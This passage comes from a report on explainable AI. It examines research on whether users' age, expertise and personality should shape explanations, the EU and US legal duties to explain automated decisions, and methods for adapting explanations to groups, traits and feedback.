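- a robot that only announced its moves, for example "I will stand still"
- a robot that displayed unlabelled numbers, which were the program's estimates of how much each possible move was worth

The students ranked the robot that gave reasons first on all five measures, which included intelligence, friendliness and how understandable it was. Friendliness was the only measure on which the crowd workers clearly preferred it to the robot that announced its moves. They valued the announcements because these confirmed that the robot was doing what it said. The students' odds of ranking the numerical robot higher were about twice those of the crowd workers. The students judged it more intelligent than the robot that announced its moves, even though they found it harder to understand, and some thought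 its numbers would help them debug it. The numbers could not have shown them why one move was better than another. Some crowd workers were in awe of the numbers too, and one inferred that the robot was intelligent because they could not understand it.

Students and crowd workers differ in more than their knowledge of AI, and the researchers measured impressions rather than understanding. Still, the result gives engineers a reason to be cautious about testing explanations on colleagues, who share their training and may read too much into raw numbers.

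The wider evidence on expertise is mixed. *Explain it Like I'm Me* (Khadar, Timma and colleagues, 2025) lists studies in which experience with AI led people to rely on explanations more appropriately and others in which it made no difference. It reports the same disagreement among studies of subject knowledge and of gender.

### Personality

Researchers have also asked whether personality matters. They usually measure the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) or need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

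Much of the evidence that personality affects how people respond to explanations comes from recommender systems. According to Ain and colleagues, Kouki and colleagues found in 2019 that the Big Five traits affected how people perceived explanations of recommendations, and that people familiar with data visualisations responded better to visual explanations. In the same year, Millecamp and colleagues compared music recommendations with and without explanations and found that need for cognition affected how people processed and benefited from the explanations. But a poor song recommendation does the listener very little harm, and Khadar and colleagues question whether findings about satisfaction apply to critical decisions.

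Nimmo and colleagues tested a wider range of characteristics with their comment filter. They recruited 149 people online, aged 18 to 67, and asked about their age, gender, experience of AI and Big Five traits. Each participant had 20 minutes to check as many of 100 comments as possible. For each comment, the screen showed the filter's label and its confidence, highlighted the ten words with the largest LIME weights and displayed the weights in a bar chart. Participants could correct the label, change the weights and add words. Afterwards they rated how much they trusted the system and how well they thought they understood it, then answered 12 questions, worth up to 15 points, that tested their understanding.

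Only age and openness were related to actual understanding, both negatively. After accounting for personality traits, scores were 0.055 points lower for each additional year of age, or about one point over 20 years. They were about half a point lower for each step up the seven-point openness scale. The regression predicts a score of about 11 points for a typical participant. Age and the five traits together explained about 11% of the variation in scores (adjusted R² = 0.111). Gender and experience of AI had no detectable relationship with understanding.

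Even the result for openness is doubtful. The researchers used a ten-item personality questionnaire known to measure openness less reliably than longer ones. They were surprised that more open people also seemed to trust the system less, and they suspect the questionnaire measured something else. The age result is more convincing, but it may not be entirely about explanations. Some of the 12 questions concerned the interface and how to adjust the weights, so older participants may have lost points because they were less used to that kind of software.

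For anyone compiling a user profile, the more important result is that people's ratings of their own understanding had almost no correlation with their test scores (0.01). The ratings rose slightly with trust in the system (0.20). Asking users whether they understood an explanation was therefore useless here for finding out who had.

Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and they warn that personalising explanations by fine-grained traits could be a "rabbit hole". They suggest that researchers use these traits partly because the data are already at hand, with recruitment platforms supplying participants' ages and genders and questionnaires supplying their personalities. Users, however, would have to fill in a questionnaire before they could get an explanation suited to their personality. That might be worthwhile for a system they used every day, but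 few systems that offer explanations to lay people are used that often.

### Whether different people need different explanations

The researchers acknowledge that the experiment couldn't show whether different people need different types of explanation, because everyone saw the same type. A trait can predict who understands an explanation without being a reason to change it, and the reverse is also possible. The invented scores below, out of 15, illustrate both cases.

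| Readers | Highlighted words | Similar past comments |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 12 | 13 |
| Older | 10 | 11 |
| Dislike detail | 11 | 13 |
| Like detail | 11 | 9 |

Both age groups do better with past comments than with highlighted words, so age is no reason to give them different explanations. Taste for detail is a reason to, because the explanation that works better for people who like detail works worse for people who don't. An experiment that used only highlighted words would miss this, since it would show a difference by age and none by taste for detail. To detect it, researchers have to compare at least two explanations and check whether the difference between them depends on the trait.

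Ain and colleagues compared visual and textual explanations of the same information in CourseMapper, with each of their 54 participants using both. The visual version had colour-coded concepts, bar charts and a word cloud, and the textual version gave the same percentages in sentences. Participants trusted the system more with the visual version (5.64 against 5.28 on a seven-point scale) and were more satisfied with it (4.21 against 4.01 on a five-point scale). Forty-six said they preferred the visual version.

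The researchers then checked whether any of ten characteristics changed these differences. Need for cognition, familiarity with visualisations and technical expertise did not. Agreeableness, conscientiousness and an intuitive decision-making style each affected at least one rating. For example, the visual version raised trust by 0.42 points among the least intuitive people but by only 0.07 among the most intuitive, a difference that could be due to chance.

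This is weak support for personalisation. Ten characteristics and four ratings make 40 combinations, four of which produced a significant result. Chance alone would produce about two, though Ain and colleagues report that they corrected for repeated testing. Even if all four effects are real, none of them involved a group that did better with text. At most, some people would do as well with text, so the visual version remains a safe choice for everyone. The researchers suggest that personalising the format by Big Five traits may be unnecessary. They attribute this to their simple design, which demanded no special skill or effort, so readers might still respond differently to a more complicated explanation.

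The study measured only how people felt about the system. A trust questionnaire can't establish Ain and colleagues' claim that the explanations fostered "appropriate trust", meaning that people relied on the system when it was right and recognised when it was wrong.

In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to approve or reject eight loan applications, either alone or with an AI system's advice. Some of those with advice also received an explanation in the form of similar cases, feature attributions, rules or counterfactuals. People with high and low need for cognition did not differ significantly in accuracy or mental effort. Cau and Spano suggest that differences found in simpler tasks may fade as tasks become more complex. Both groups gave most weight to the facts about the loan, then to the explanation,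 and least to the system's prediction and its stated confidence and accuracy. Cau and Spano still recommend tailoring explanations to personality traits, although their result for need for cognition gives little reason to do so.

The study by Khadar and colleagues comes closest to replicating the comment-filter experiment, and it also had 149 participants. They replaced the short personality questionnaire with a 44-item one, and tested people's knowledge of machine learning as well as asking them to rate their own proficiency. Participants judged whether each of eight people in old American census data earned more than $50,000 a year, first alone and then with a model's prediction and a SHAP chart. The researchers chose difficult cases, and the model was wrong about four of the eight. They compared each participant's two attempts to measure how the system changed the participant's judgement.

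Simple linear models again showed very little. More flexible models, which the researchers describe as exploratory, linked conscientiousness to changes in confidence, and a combination of neuroticism and experience with machine learning to changes in trust. Khadar and colleagues conclude that the field's usual measurements are too crude. They may be right, but exploratory models can also pick up chance patterns, and researchers would have to confirm these links with new participants before designers could use them. Everyone saw the same type of explanation in this study too, so it could not show who would have been better off with another.

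The two experiments also provide little evidence about expertise, because neither group of participants allowed a proper comparison of complete novices with specialists. The participants who checked comments rated their experience of AI at about 3 out of 10 on average, and nearly all gave ratings between 1 and 4. Khadar and colleagues admitted only people who answered at least half of their questions about machine learning correctly.

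Nimmo and colleagues want researchers to study broad groups, such as data scientists, subject experts and regulators, before turning to finer differences. Their own data can't show that this would work better, because all their participants did the same task for the same purpose. A stronger, practical argument is that designers can ask moderators what they need to know and build an explanation that answers it. Knowing that a moderator is 60 helps a designer much less, since, as Nimmo and colleagues point out, nobody yet knows what kind of explanation would help older people understand more.

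## What the law requires people to be told

Designers usually have to find out why a person wants an explanation. Where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, gives someone a right to an explanation of an automated decision, it also sets the main purpose, which is to let that person contest the decision. The EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation, which has no practical effect yet. Since the 1970s, American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit.

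### Decisions the GDPR covers

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human involved. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Where it relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the result, give their point of view and demand that a human intervene.

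Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the expected consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide the same information without being asked. Article 12 requires the information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, in clear and plain language.

None of these articles contains the word "explanation". The word appears in recital 71, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the regulation but don't create rights by themselves. Lawyers therefore argued for years about whether the GDPR gave anyone a right to an explanation.

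They also argued about the word "solely", because the company that calculates a score is often not the one that acts on it. The EU Court of Justice addressed this in a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, which the law firm Arthur Cox summarises in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The court ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, keep or end a contract. The clinic's heart-risk flag probably isn't an automated decision if a doctor weighs it against everything else known about the patient. This is less clear if the doctor always follows the flag.

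### A refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the EU settled the argument about explanations on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the judgment calls CK, because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, had used an automated assessment and found her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company objected that this was a trade secret. It had given her a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. The company told CK nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the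 company had already done its duty, so she went to court again.

The score the company had sent her showed very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the refusal. The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to give her. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

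### Why a formula is not enough

The Court of Justice began with the word "meaningful", whose sense varies between the language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian version uses a word for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions use words that stress importance. The English and German words can mean either that the information is easy to understand or that it has some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be both understandable and useful.

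The Court reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. It concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" and allow the person to understand which of their data the system used. The complexity of the system does not excuse an organisation from providing this explanation.

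Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court objected to the "mere communication" of a formula, so an organisation can presumably provide one alongside a proper explanation. The clinic's table would probably meet the standard by itself, since a patient can add up the points.

The Court also suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court didn't require one or say that it would always be enough. A single counterfactual could also leave out something the person has a right to know. For example, "We would have approved you with a higher income" doesn't reveal that the system also used the applicant's address.

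The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. The Court held that the company had to explain any difference between its real assessment and the score it sent CK. A plausible explanation about equal weights would not be enough if the company had refused her on some other basis.

An explanation must cover all the relevant information about the procedure and still be concise, which is hard for larger models, such as one with 300 inputs. The Court gave no rule for choosing what to leave out. A bank could put the main factors first and the full list of data in an annex, but national courts must decide whether that satisfies the law.

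### Trade secrets

A company cannot withhold an explanation just by calling it a trade secret. It must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the scores the expert wanted CK to have for comparison.

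The authority or court has to balance the person's right of access against trade secrets case by case. Austrian law denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow this. The balancing may lead to partial disclosure, but the person should still receive something.

This procedure also helps with the problem that readers can't check short explanations. CK could not have told from a few plain sentences whether they described the real assessment, but an authority with the formula and the comparison scores could. However, the Court described the procedure for cases in which a company claims secrecy, and did not require anyone to check every explanation.

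### Two ways to explain a refused loan

The two explanations below are illustrations. They concern the same invented bank, which uses a very simple model to decide on loans. The first would fail the Court's test:

> We refused your application because p = 0.27, which is below 0.5. We calculated p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = 1.35 + 0.5x₁ − 0.4x₂ − 0.6x₃ + 0.1x₄.

This is an exact account of the model, but the applicant can't tell what x₁ to x₄ stand for. Even with a key, most applicants would struggle to work out what had counted against them. The second illustration should meet the test:

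> Our computer system refused your application for a loan of €8,000. No member of staff was involved. The system used four facts about you: your income (€2,400 a month), your repayments on other debts (€600 a month), your missed payments in the past year (2) and your time in your current job (6 months). Higher income and a longer time in the job count in your favour, and repayments and missed payments count against you. The system combines these into a total and approves applications whose total reaches a fixed level. With everything else unchanged, we would have approved the loan if you had missed no payments, if your other repayments had been €350 a month or less, or if your income had been at least €4,400 a month. Even five years in your job would not have been enough. If any of these facts is wrong, or you disagree with the decision, you can ask a member of staff to review it and tell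 them anything you think we should consider.

Both explanations describe the same calculation. Here x₁ is income in thousands of euros, x₂ is repayments in hundreds, x₃ is missed payments and x₄ is years in the job. The applicant's z is −1 and has to reach 0 for approval. Setting missed payments to zero raises it by 1.2. The second explanation lets her notice that one of the "missed" payments was a bank error. Correcting that error alone would raise z to −0.4, which is still too low, so she would know she needed another argument too.

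### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR right may not cover a decision when a person makes the final choice with substantial help from an AI system. The AI Act partly fills this gap. The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when they are affected by a decision that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, even if the decision is not fully automated. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

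The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. If a loan officer refuses someone after reading an AI-generated score, the bank would have to explain how the score affected the decision and what else mattered. The duty falls on the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, not on the company that built it.

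Article 86 covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Medical devices generally come under a different annex, so a patient will often have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of a diagnosis made with AI.

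Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that it may have limited practical effect given the GDPR. The SCHUFA ruling strengthens that argument because it brings many scores within the GDPR even when another company acts on them. Article 86 matters most when a human decision-maker uses the AI system's output without relying on it heavily.

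Deployers must understand a system before they can explain its decisions, so the European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that are "comprehensible to deployers" and cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight measures. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover how the system performs for particular groups.

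Article 13 of the AI Act requires the instructions to describe a system's capacity to provide explanatory information only "where applicable", so not every system has to explain each output. A bank that buys a scoring system without checking whether it can explain its outputs could still owe its customers an explanation under the GDPR, and might have no good way to produce one.

### Dates after the 2026 changes

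The AI Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

| Date | Effect on explanations |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 86 applies formally, but no system yet counts as high-risk |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 13 applies to systems listed in Annex III, and Article 86 takes practical effect |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 13 applies to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I |
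| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The first row follows from a presentation the European Commission gave member states while the change was still a proposal. According to the slides, included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), Article 86 can apply but have no practical effect, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply yet.

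The Act also exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly or they are intended for public authorities. On this wording, a bank that refuses a loan in 2029 using an unchanged scoring system from 2026 may owe no explanation under Article 86, although the GDPR has no such exception.

The GDPR itself may change. The Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22, but *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text among member states appeared to drop the rewrite. EDRi welcomed its apparent removal. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states had agreed their position and would negotiate with Parliament. The articles the Court interpreted in CK's case remain in force until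 those talks produce a new law.

### Credit refusals in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision. The lender must give the principal reasons it actually relied on. It can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards.

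The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It also describes ways to choose the reasons. For example, a lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. This method is a feature attribution in which the commentary sets the comparison group.

An American notice can be much less informative than the second loan illustration. Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and under the commentary they can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The bank in that illustration could give missed payments and existing debts as its reasons without mentioning the €350 threshold. The applicant would know where to look for errors but not how large a change she needed.

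The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 stating that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. The bureau has withdrawn a large amount of its guidance since 2025, but lenders must still give reasons because that duty comes from the statute and Regulation B.

### An ordinary reader, not an individual one

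All these laws require some information specific to the person. CK was entitled to know how the company had used her data, and a general description of credit scoring would not have been enough. But none of them requires an organisation to adapt the wording or level of detail to an individual's education, personality or knowledge of AI.

Article 12 of the GDPR comes closest to tailoring explanations when it requires particular care with information addressed to children, though this tailors information to a group rather than an individual. Recital 58 adds that organisations should use visualisation where appropriate. In explaining the purpose of Article 12, the Court wrote that the person must be able "fully to understand" the information. A lawyer could argue from this that an explanation has to work for the actual individual, but the article's requirements concern clear language and form.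 European data protection authorities interpret "intelligible" as understandable to an average member of the intended audience.

The AI Act's articles on explanations do not require them to be tailored to individuals. Article 86 does not mention the recipient's abilities, and Article 13 treats deployers as a class. Article 4, which the 2026 regulation rewrote, requires organisations to support their staff's understanding of AI, taking into account the staff's technical knowledge, experience, education and training. It does not require organisations to personalise explanations or to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding.

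The law therefore sets a lower standard than causability does. An organisation must provide an explanation that its audience should be able to understand, but none of these provisions requires it to test whether anyone did. It may offer a shorter version, a diagram or a conversation with a staff member to people who want one. If it collects facts about their personalities to do this, those facts are also personal data, and it needs a lawful reason under the GDPR to use them.

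## Adapting explanations to groups, traits and feedback

The law lets an organisation write one explanation for an average member of its audience. An organisation that wants to do better has to decide what to change and which facts about the recipient should determine the change. Munduku (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, credits Schneider and Handali with separating these two decisions, which are easy to confuse. If the clinic knows that a patient is a nurse, it may want to send her a more technical explanation, but her job justifies this only if such explanations help nurses understand their own results better.

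### What can be changed

| What changes | Example for the clinic's patient |
|---|---|
| Content | The two changes that would lift the flag, instead of the table of points |
| Form | A bar chart of the points, instead of a sentence |
| Detail | The two changes alone, or with the points and the threshold as well |
| Timing | Together with the result, or only when she asks |

Adapting the content is riskiest, because readers can't consider facts they never see. Tintarev and Masthoff, whose work Munduku summarises, personalised explanations of recommendations by mentioning the features that interested each user most. Users were more satisfied with these explanations but made worse decisions. The clinic could make the same mistake with a patient who cares mainly about her diet. An explanation that focused on cholesterol might please her, but lowering her cholesterol would not remove the flag.

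Explanations that follow general advice about content still need testing. Researchers often recommend contrastive explanations, which show why the system gave one answer instead of another. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, compared six explanations that differed in their contrasts and in how selective they were. The contrastive ones were not generally the most popular or the easiest to understand, and people's judgements depended on who they were and on what the system was explaining.

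The format of an explanation may matter less than designers expect. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports an online experiment with explanations in the form of pictures, rules and sentences. Having an explanation made a difference, but its format did not. The level of detail is easier to match to an audience. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, cite a study by M. Kim and others of an AI system for managing a speech impairment. Patients and clinicians saw both a shorter and a more detailed explanation, and patients preferred the shorter one and clinicians the more detailed one.

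The simplest approach is to give an explanation only when a user asks for one. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) contrasts this with explanations that a system triggers itself, for example when it detects an anomaly. Waiting for a request avoids interruptions, but it helps only people who notice the option to ask and realise that they need an explanation, so it misses those who have confidently misunderstood the result.

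An organisation can choose among these changes based on the user's group, a measured trait or what the user has done before. Each basis requires more information than the one above it in the table.

| Basis | What the system must know | Cost in privacy | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | The user's role, or which version they want | Very low | Members of a group have different purposes |
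| Trait | A test score, or an estimate from behaviour | High, especially if the system infers the trait without asking | The trait doesn't predict which explanation helps |
| Feedback | What the user saw, liked and got wrong | Grows with use | There is too little feedback, or it measures the wrong thing |

### A version for each group

The clinic could adapt its explanations to groups by writing one version for patients and another for doctors. Readers can choose which one to read, so the clinic doesn't need to store anything about them. A patient who is a nurse can also read the doctors' version without telling anyone her job.

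Caro-Martínez, Liret and colleagues (2024), in *Building Personalised XAI Experiences Through iSee*, describe a platform that helps designers prepare such versions. A designer enters details of the AI model and describes typical users, called "personas". Each persona includes the user's knowledge of the subject, their knowledge of AI and the questions they would ask. The platform then looks for similar past projects and recommends the explanation methods that worked in them, from a library of 70. Users later pick their own persona in a chatbot, choose a question, read the explanation and fill in a questionnaire.

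A designer can attach different questions to different personas, separating doctors who act on the clinic's flags from doctors who check which patients the score misses. The designer still has to think of both personas, and a doctor who wants to contest a flag may not find the right question in either list.

iSee's recommendations also depend on users' questionnaires, which typically measure satisfaction, trust or how good an explanation seemed. In the comment-filter experiment by Nimmo and colleagues, people's ratings of their own understanding barely correlated with their test scores. So if users like an explanation but misunderstand it, iSee could still count it as a success and recommend it to another designer.

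Another risk is that the versions differ less than intended. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), a language model wrote explanations for different profiles, including experts and non-experts, and people tried to identify the profile each one was written for. They answered correctly 49.8% of the time in a study about construction and 62.4% of the time in one about agriculture. A designer can catch this problem with little effort by asking a few colleagues to sort the versions by profile before any user sees them.

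### Rules based on traits

A trait rule uses a person's test score to decide how to present explanations. For example, a system might open explanations automatically for people who score low on need for cognition (the enjoyment of effortful thinking) and show them to everyone else only on request. Some of the most detailed evidence for such rules comes from two University of British Columbia studies of the same tutoring program.

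The ACSP applet is a program that teaches an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, such as drawing up a timetable in which no teacher has to be in two rooms at once. The program tracks which buttons students press and how long they pause, and uses this to predict whether they are learning well. If it predicts that they aren't, it offers a hint, such as to use the reset button less. Students can then view up to six pages on why they received the hint and how the program chose it. These pages explain the program's assessment of the student rather than the algorithm it teaches.

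In the earlier study, *Toward Personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2021) compared 24 students who opened these explanations with 17 who had no access to them. They measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that students achieved between a test before the session and one after it. The average was 0.49 with explanations and 0.45 without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.7). But students who had read the explanations trusted the hints more and rated them as more helpful.

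The overall result may hide opposite effects. Students low in conscientiousness tended to learn more with explanations, while those high in it tended to learn less. Conati and colleagues suggest that conscientious students follow a hint even without an explanation, whereas others need a reason. They propose actively offering explanations to less conscientious students and perhaps withdrawing them from the others.

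One interaction (p = 0.035) is weak evidence for that conclusion. The researchers tested eleven characteristics, one at a time, for an effect on how much explanations helped learning. If none of them made any difference and the tests were independent, there would still be a 43% chance of at least one result below 0.05. The students with explanations were also partly self-selected, because the comparison leaves out six who had access to the explanations but never opened them, while the group without access must have included some students who would have ignored them too.

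Conati and colleagues also found that students low in need for cognition spent less time looking at the explanations. From this and the result for conscientiousness, Bahel and colleagues reasoned that students low in both traits would benefit from explanations but were unlikely to open them. For these students, the first page of the explanation now opened beside the hint, and students who tried to close the explanation within 27 seconds saw a prompt to reconsider. Students high in need for cognition had spent a median of 27 seconds on the explanation in the earlier study.

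They recruited only students who scored below the earlier group's median on both traits, which ruled out about 70% of potential participants. After they removed three students who never received a hint, 20 students remained with the new version and 16 with the original, which showed explanations only on request.

| | Upfront | On request |
|---|---|---|
| Students who read beyond the first page | 14 of 20 | 3 of 16 |
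| Average attention per hint | 34.1 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
| Average learning gain | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The attention figures come from an eye tracker and cover 16 students in one group and 14 in the other, because the researchers excluded outliers and students whose data were lost. They also removed one outlier per group from the learning data. Both differences are statistically significant. The students who saw explanations upfront also felt they understood the hints better.

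The automatic opening probably accounts for most of the extra attention. Only ten students saw the box, and seven of them dismissed it. Four of those seven had already spent more than 27 seconds on an earlier explanation, so the box prompted them to reread material they knew. Six students rated the new version as confusing or distracting. When asked why, two said the explanations were too wordy, two thought the hints themselves were unimportant, and two said the windows appeared too often.

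The gain in learning is harder to accept. The standardised effect of 2.88 is enormous for a window that opens by itself (the paper counts 1.2 as very large), and the pages don't teach the subject of the test, though they could have helped by persuading students to follow the hints. Bahel and colleagues cite a moderate correlation between attention and learning across all students. But the upfront group was higher on both, so pooling the groups would produce a correlation even if attention made no difference within either group. In the control group, the two students who spent by far the longest on the later pages learned very little.

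Even if the whole gain is real, it doesn't support choosing the timing of explanations by trait, because every participant was low in both traits. Other students might benefit just as much from getting explanations upfront instead of having to ask for them. The only reason to think otherwise is the earlier study, which didn't test timing because it compared having explanations with not having them. To justify tailoring by trait, researchers would have to try both timings with both kinds of student and find that the better one differed between them.

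Until someone does that, opening the first explanation for everybody is the simpler policy. Two studies of a music recommender by Millecamp and colleagues, described by Conati and colleagues, give it some support. In the first, listeners had to open the explanations themselves, and need for cognition mattered. In the second, the explanations were always visible, and the researchers no longer found this effect. Showing everyone the explanation may therefore remove this difference between listeners, so the system wouldn't need to measure the trait. However, openness and musical sophistication affected some of the listeners' responses in the second study.

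Millecamp, Conati and Verbert (2022), in *Knowing me, knowing you*, then designed explanations of song recommendations around those three traits. They varied whether an explanation appeared with the song or on request, and whether it was a single sentence or also included graphs comparing the song with the listener's tastes. According to Bahel and colleagues, listeners with little musical sophistication preferred the sentence alone, while listeners low in openness preferred the version with graphs. These findings conflict for a listener who is low in both. The results concern preferences, and a listener can prefer a graph without understanding the recommendation any better.

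Hostetter and colleagues, whom Bahel and colleagues also cite, tailored explanations to a characteristic closer to the user's purpose. Their tutor suggested whether students should solve a probability exercise alone, work on it with the tutor or watch the tutor solve it. It explained each suggestion in one sentence, giving different reasons to students who mainly wanted to learn and those who mainly wanted to finish efficiently. These explanations improved learning. A rule like this needs only one fact about the student, which a tutor could ask for directly, and the student can see why it matters.

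Personality is harder to determine. Conati and colleagues mention research on inferring personality and cognitive abilities from the way people use a program, so that users wouldn't have to fill in a questionnaire. But a student who clicks on a hint doesn't expect the tutoring program to infer that she lacks conscientiousness. She may also find it hard to correct a wrong inference she doesn't know about.

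Rules based on traits also don't carry over reliably from one task to another. In the loan experiment by Cau and Spano, need for cognition made no significant difference to accuracy. They point out that most of the earlier studies that did find differences made people request explanations or make an initial decision before seeing the AI's advice. A rule that works in a music player could therefore fail in a bank, and the bank would have to run its own experiment to find out.

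### Learning from feedback

A system may not need to know a person's personality if it can observe what they do with explanations. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that some people accepted wrong advice much more readily than others and that each person's tendency stayed stable throughout the study. Personality tests barely predicted this tendency. A system could instead record a person's first few decisions and start adapting to the tendency itself.

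Feedback can be ambiguous, however. *SNAPE-PM* (2025) describes a program that estimates a listener's expertise and attentiveness from their responses and uses these estimates to choose its next statement. Its developers tested it on simulated listeners, including one whose attentiveness and speed of understanding changed every 30 steps. The program adapted faster with more feedback. But both estimates depended on positive responses, so its estimate of expertise also changed with the listener's attention. A real expert who stopped nodding because she was bored might start receiving explanations for beginners.

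Users may also prefer explanations that don't help them perform best. A system that learns only what users like may give them explanations that lead to mistakes, while one that tracks only mistakes may keep showing them a format they dislike. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) built a program that tries to balance users' preferences with their performance.

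Their participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a small city with blocked roads. At each junction, an assistant suggested a direction and explained it with a sentence, a heat map over the view of the road, or a decision tree (a flowchart of true-or-false checks). About 30% of the suggestions were wrong. The researchers had told participants that they could recognise these because the explanation would mention something irrelevant, such as the weather or the radio. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so the experiment tested how easily people could spot a bad reason in each format, not whether the formats describe a real model faithfully.

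The program chooses a format at each junction as follows:

1. For each format, it counts the participant's right and wrong turns. It also counts how often the participant said yes or no when asked whether they wanted more explanations of that kind.
2. It turns the wrong turns into a penalty for each format, and the "no" answers into a separate penalty.
3. It converts each set of penalties into weights that add up to 1, with a higher weight for a lower penalty. This gives one set of weights for performance and one for preference.
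4. A neural network predicts which way the participant will turn, using the car's position and direction, the goal and the nearest roadblock. The network also has a few adjustable numbers for each person, which it updates as that person drives.
5. The program mixes the two sets of weights. It relies mainly on performance if it expects a wrong turn and mainly on preference if it expects a right one, and then draws a format at random using the mixed weights.

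The description of the penalty in the text is

penalty = (wrong × total ÷ right) ÷ n,

where n is the number of formats with at least one wrong turn. For preferences, "no" answers take the place of wrong turns and "yes" answers the place of right ones. The weights come from the softmax function, which raises the number e to the power of minus each penalty and divides each result by their sum.

In this invented example, a participant has seen each format 10 times. She took 2 wrong turns with language, so the penalty is (2 × 10 ÷ 8) ÷ 3, or 0.83. The table gives the rest of the example.

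| | Language | Heat map | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong turns out of 10 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Penalty for wrong turns | 0.83 | 3.33 | 2.22 |
| Performance weight | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Dislikes out of 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Penalty for dislikes | 3.33 | 2.22 | 0.37 |
| Preference weight | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.83 |

She does best with language but prefers decision trees. If the network predicts with a probability of 0.8 that she will take a wrong turn, the performance weights count for 0.8 and the preference weights for 0.2. The chance of language is then 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.04, or 61%, and the chance of a tree is 32%. If the network instead predicts with a probability of 0.8 that she will take the correct turn, the 0.8 and 0.2 swap, and she gets a tree 70% of the time and language only 18%.

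The equation printed in the paper differs from this description because it multiplies the number of wrong turns by itself instead of by the total. This is probably a misprint, since the text explains the factor as the ratio of total to positive interactions, but anyone who copied the equation would get a less decisive program. In the example, it would choose language 49% of the time instead of 61% before a likely mistake, and a tree 55% of the time instead of 70% before a likely correct turn.

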